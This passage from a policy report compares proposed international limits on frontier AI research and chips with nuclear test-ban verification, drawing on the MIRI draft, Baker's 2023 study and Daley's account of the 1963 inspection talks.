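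Limiting research is the only one of these remedies that slows the underlying progress, for legal and hidden runs alike. It is also the most intrusive. The MIRI draft would ban people from publishing or teaching prohibited research, and inspectors could interview researchers and track where they work. In the debate about *AI 2040*, one reply warned that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and the evidence that a system is safe.

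Enforcement might be feasible for the largest projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier models. But they concede that a few people exploring a different approach on ordinary hardware could escape notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, covering secret projects, declared organizations, declared chips and the wider spread of the technology. It ranks them by an informal cost-benefit assessment, so the chance of catching a violation remains unmeasured.

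One variant of Plan A would restrict the supply of chips and let research continue more slowly. A supporter in the *AI 2040* debate thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years. The variant would spare researchers most of the surveillance, but complying states would have smaller reserves, and any hidden chips would make up a larger share of the world's computing.

### Direct comparisons with the test ban

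Few authors have compared limits on AI directly with the nuclear test ban, and none seems to have worked out what would count as a militarily significant training run. The MIRI researchers use the test-ban treaties mainly as precedents for numerical caps and for controls introduced in stages.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed nuclear test bans, limits on nuclear arsenals, and limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. The strongest monitoring system for each kind of agreement had no known major failures. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale training would be no worse than those states had managed in nuclear arms control. The preparations include developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and setting up a limited early system that states could expand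 quickly.

The nuclear record is less reassuring about hidden sites. A list of known failures cannot include violations that nobody discovered, and Baker wrote before the United States accused China of a secret test. Baker also found that early inspections under the NPT repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear facilities, the closest parallel to a hidden data center. The weapons programs behind those facilities all became known or ended before they produced a weapon. A hidden AI project might need only months to finish training, which would leave much less time to detect it after inspectors first missed it.

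Daley is more cautious and starts from the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Daley expects the same argument over the smallest hidden training run that monitors must be able to detect, and over how reliably and quickly they must detect it. Governments that fear spying will restrict access, and the remaining doubt will lead opponents to demand more access, which will increase the fear of spying.

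Daley treats the test ban as a guide to method but doubts that the strategic situations are alike. Some nuclear agreements were possible partly because both sides accepted that each could destroy the other, and a race for a permanent lead in AI may give neither side a similar reason for restraint. Daley still wants governments, companies and independent scientists to test monitoring methods together before negotiating positions become fixed. Seismologists spent two decades on similar joint work before the CTBT. Joint work on AI would need much shorter cycles because training methods improve quickly.
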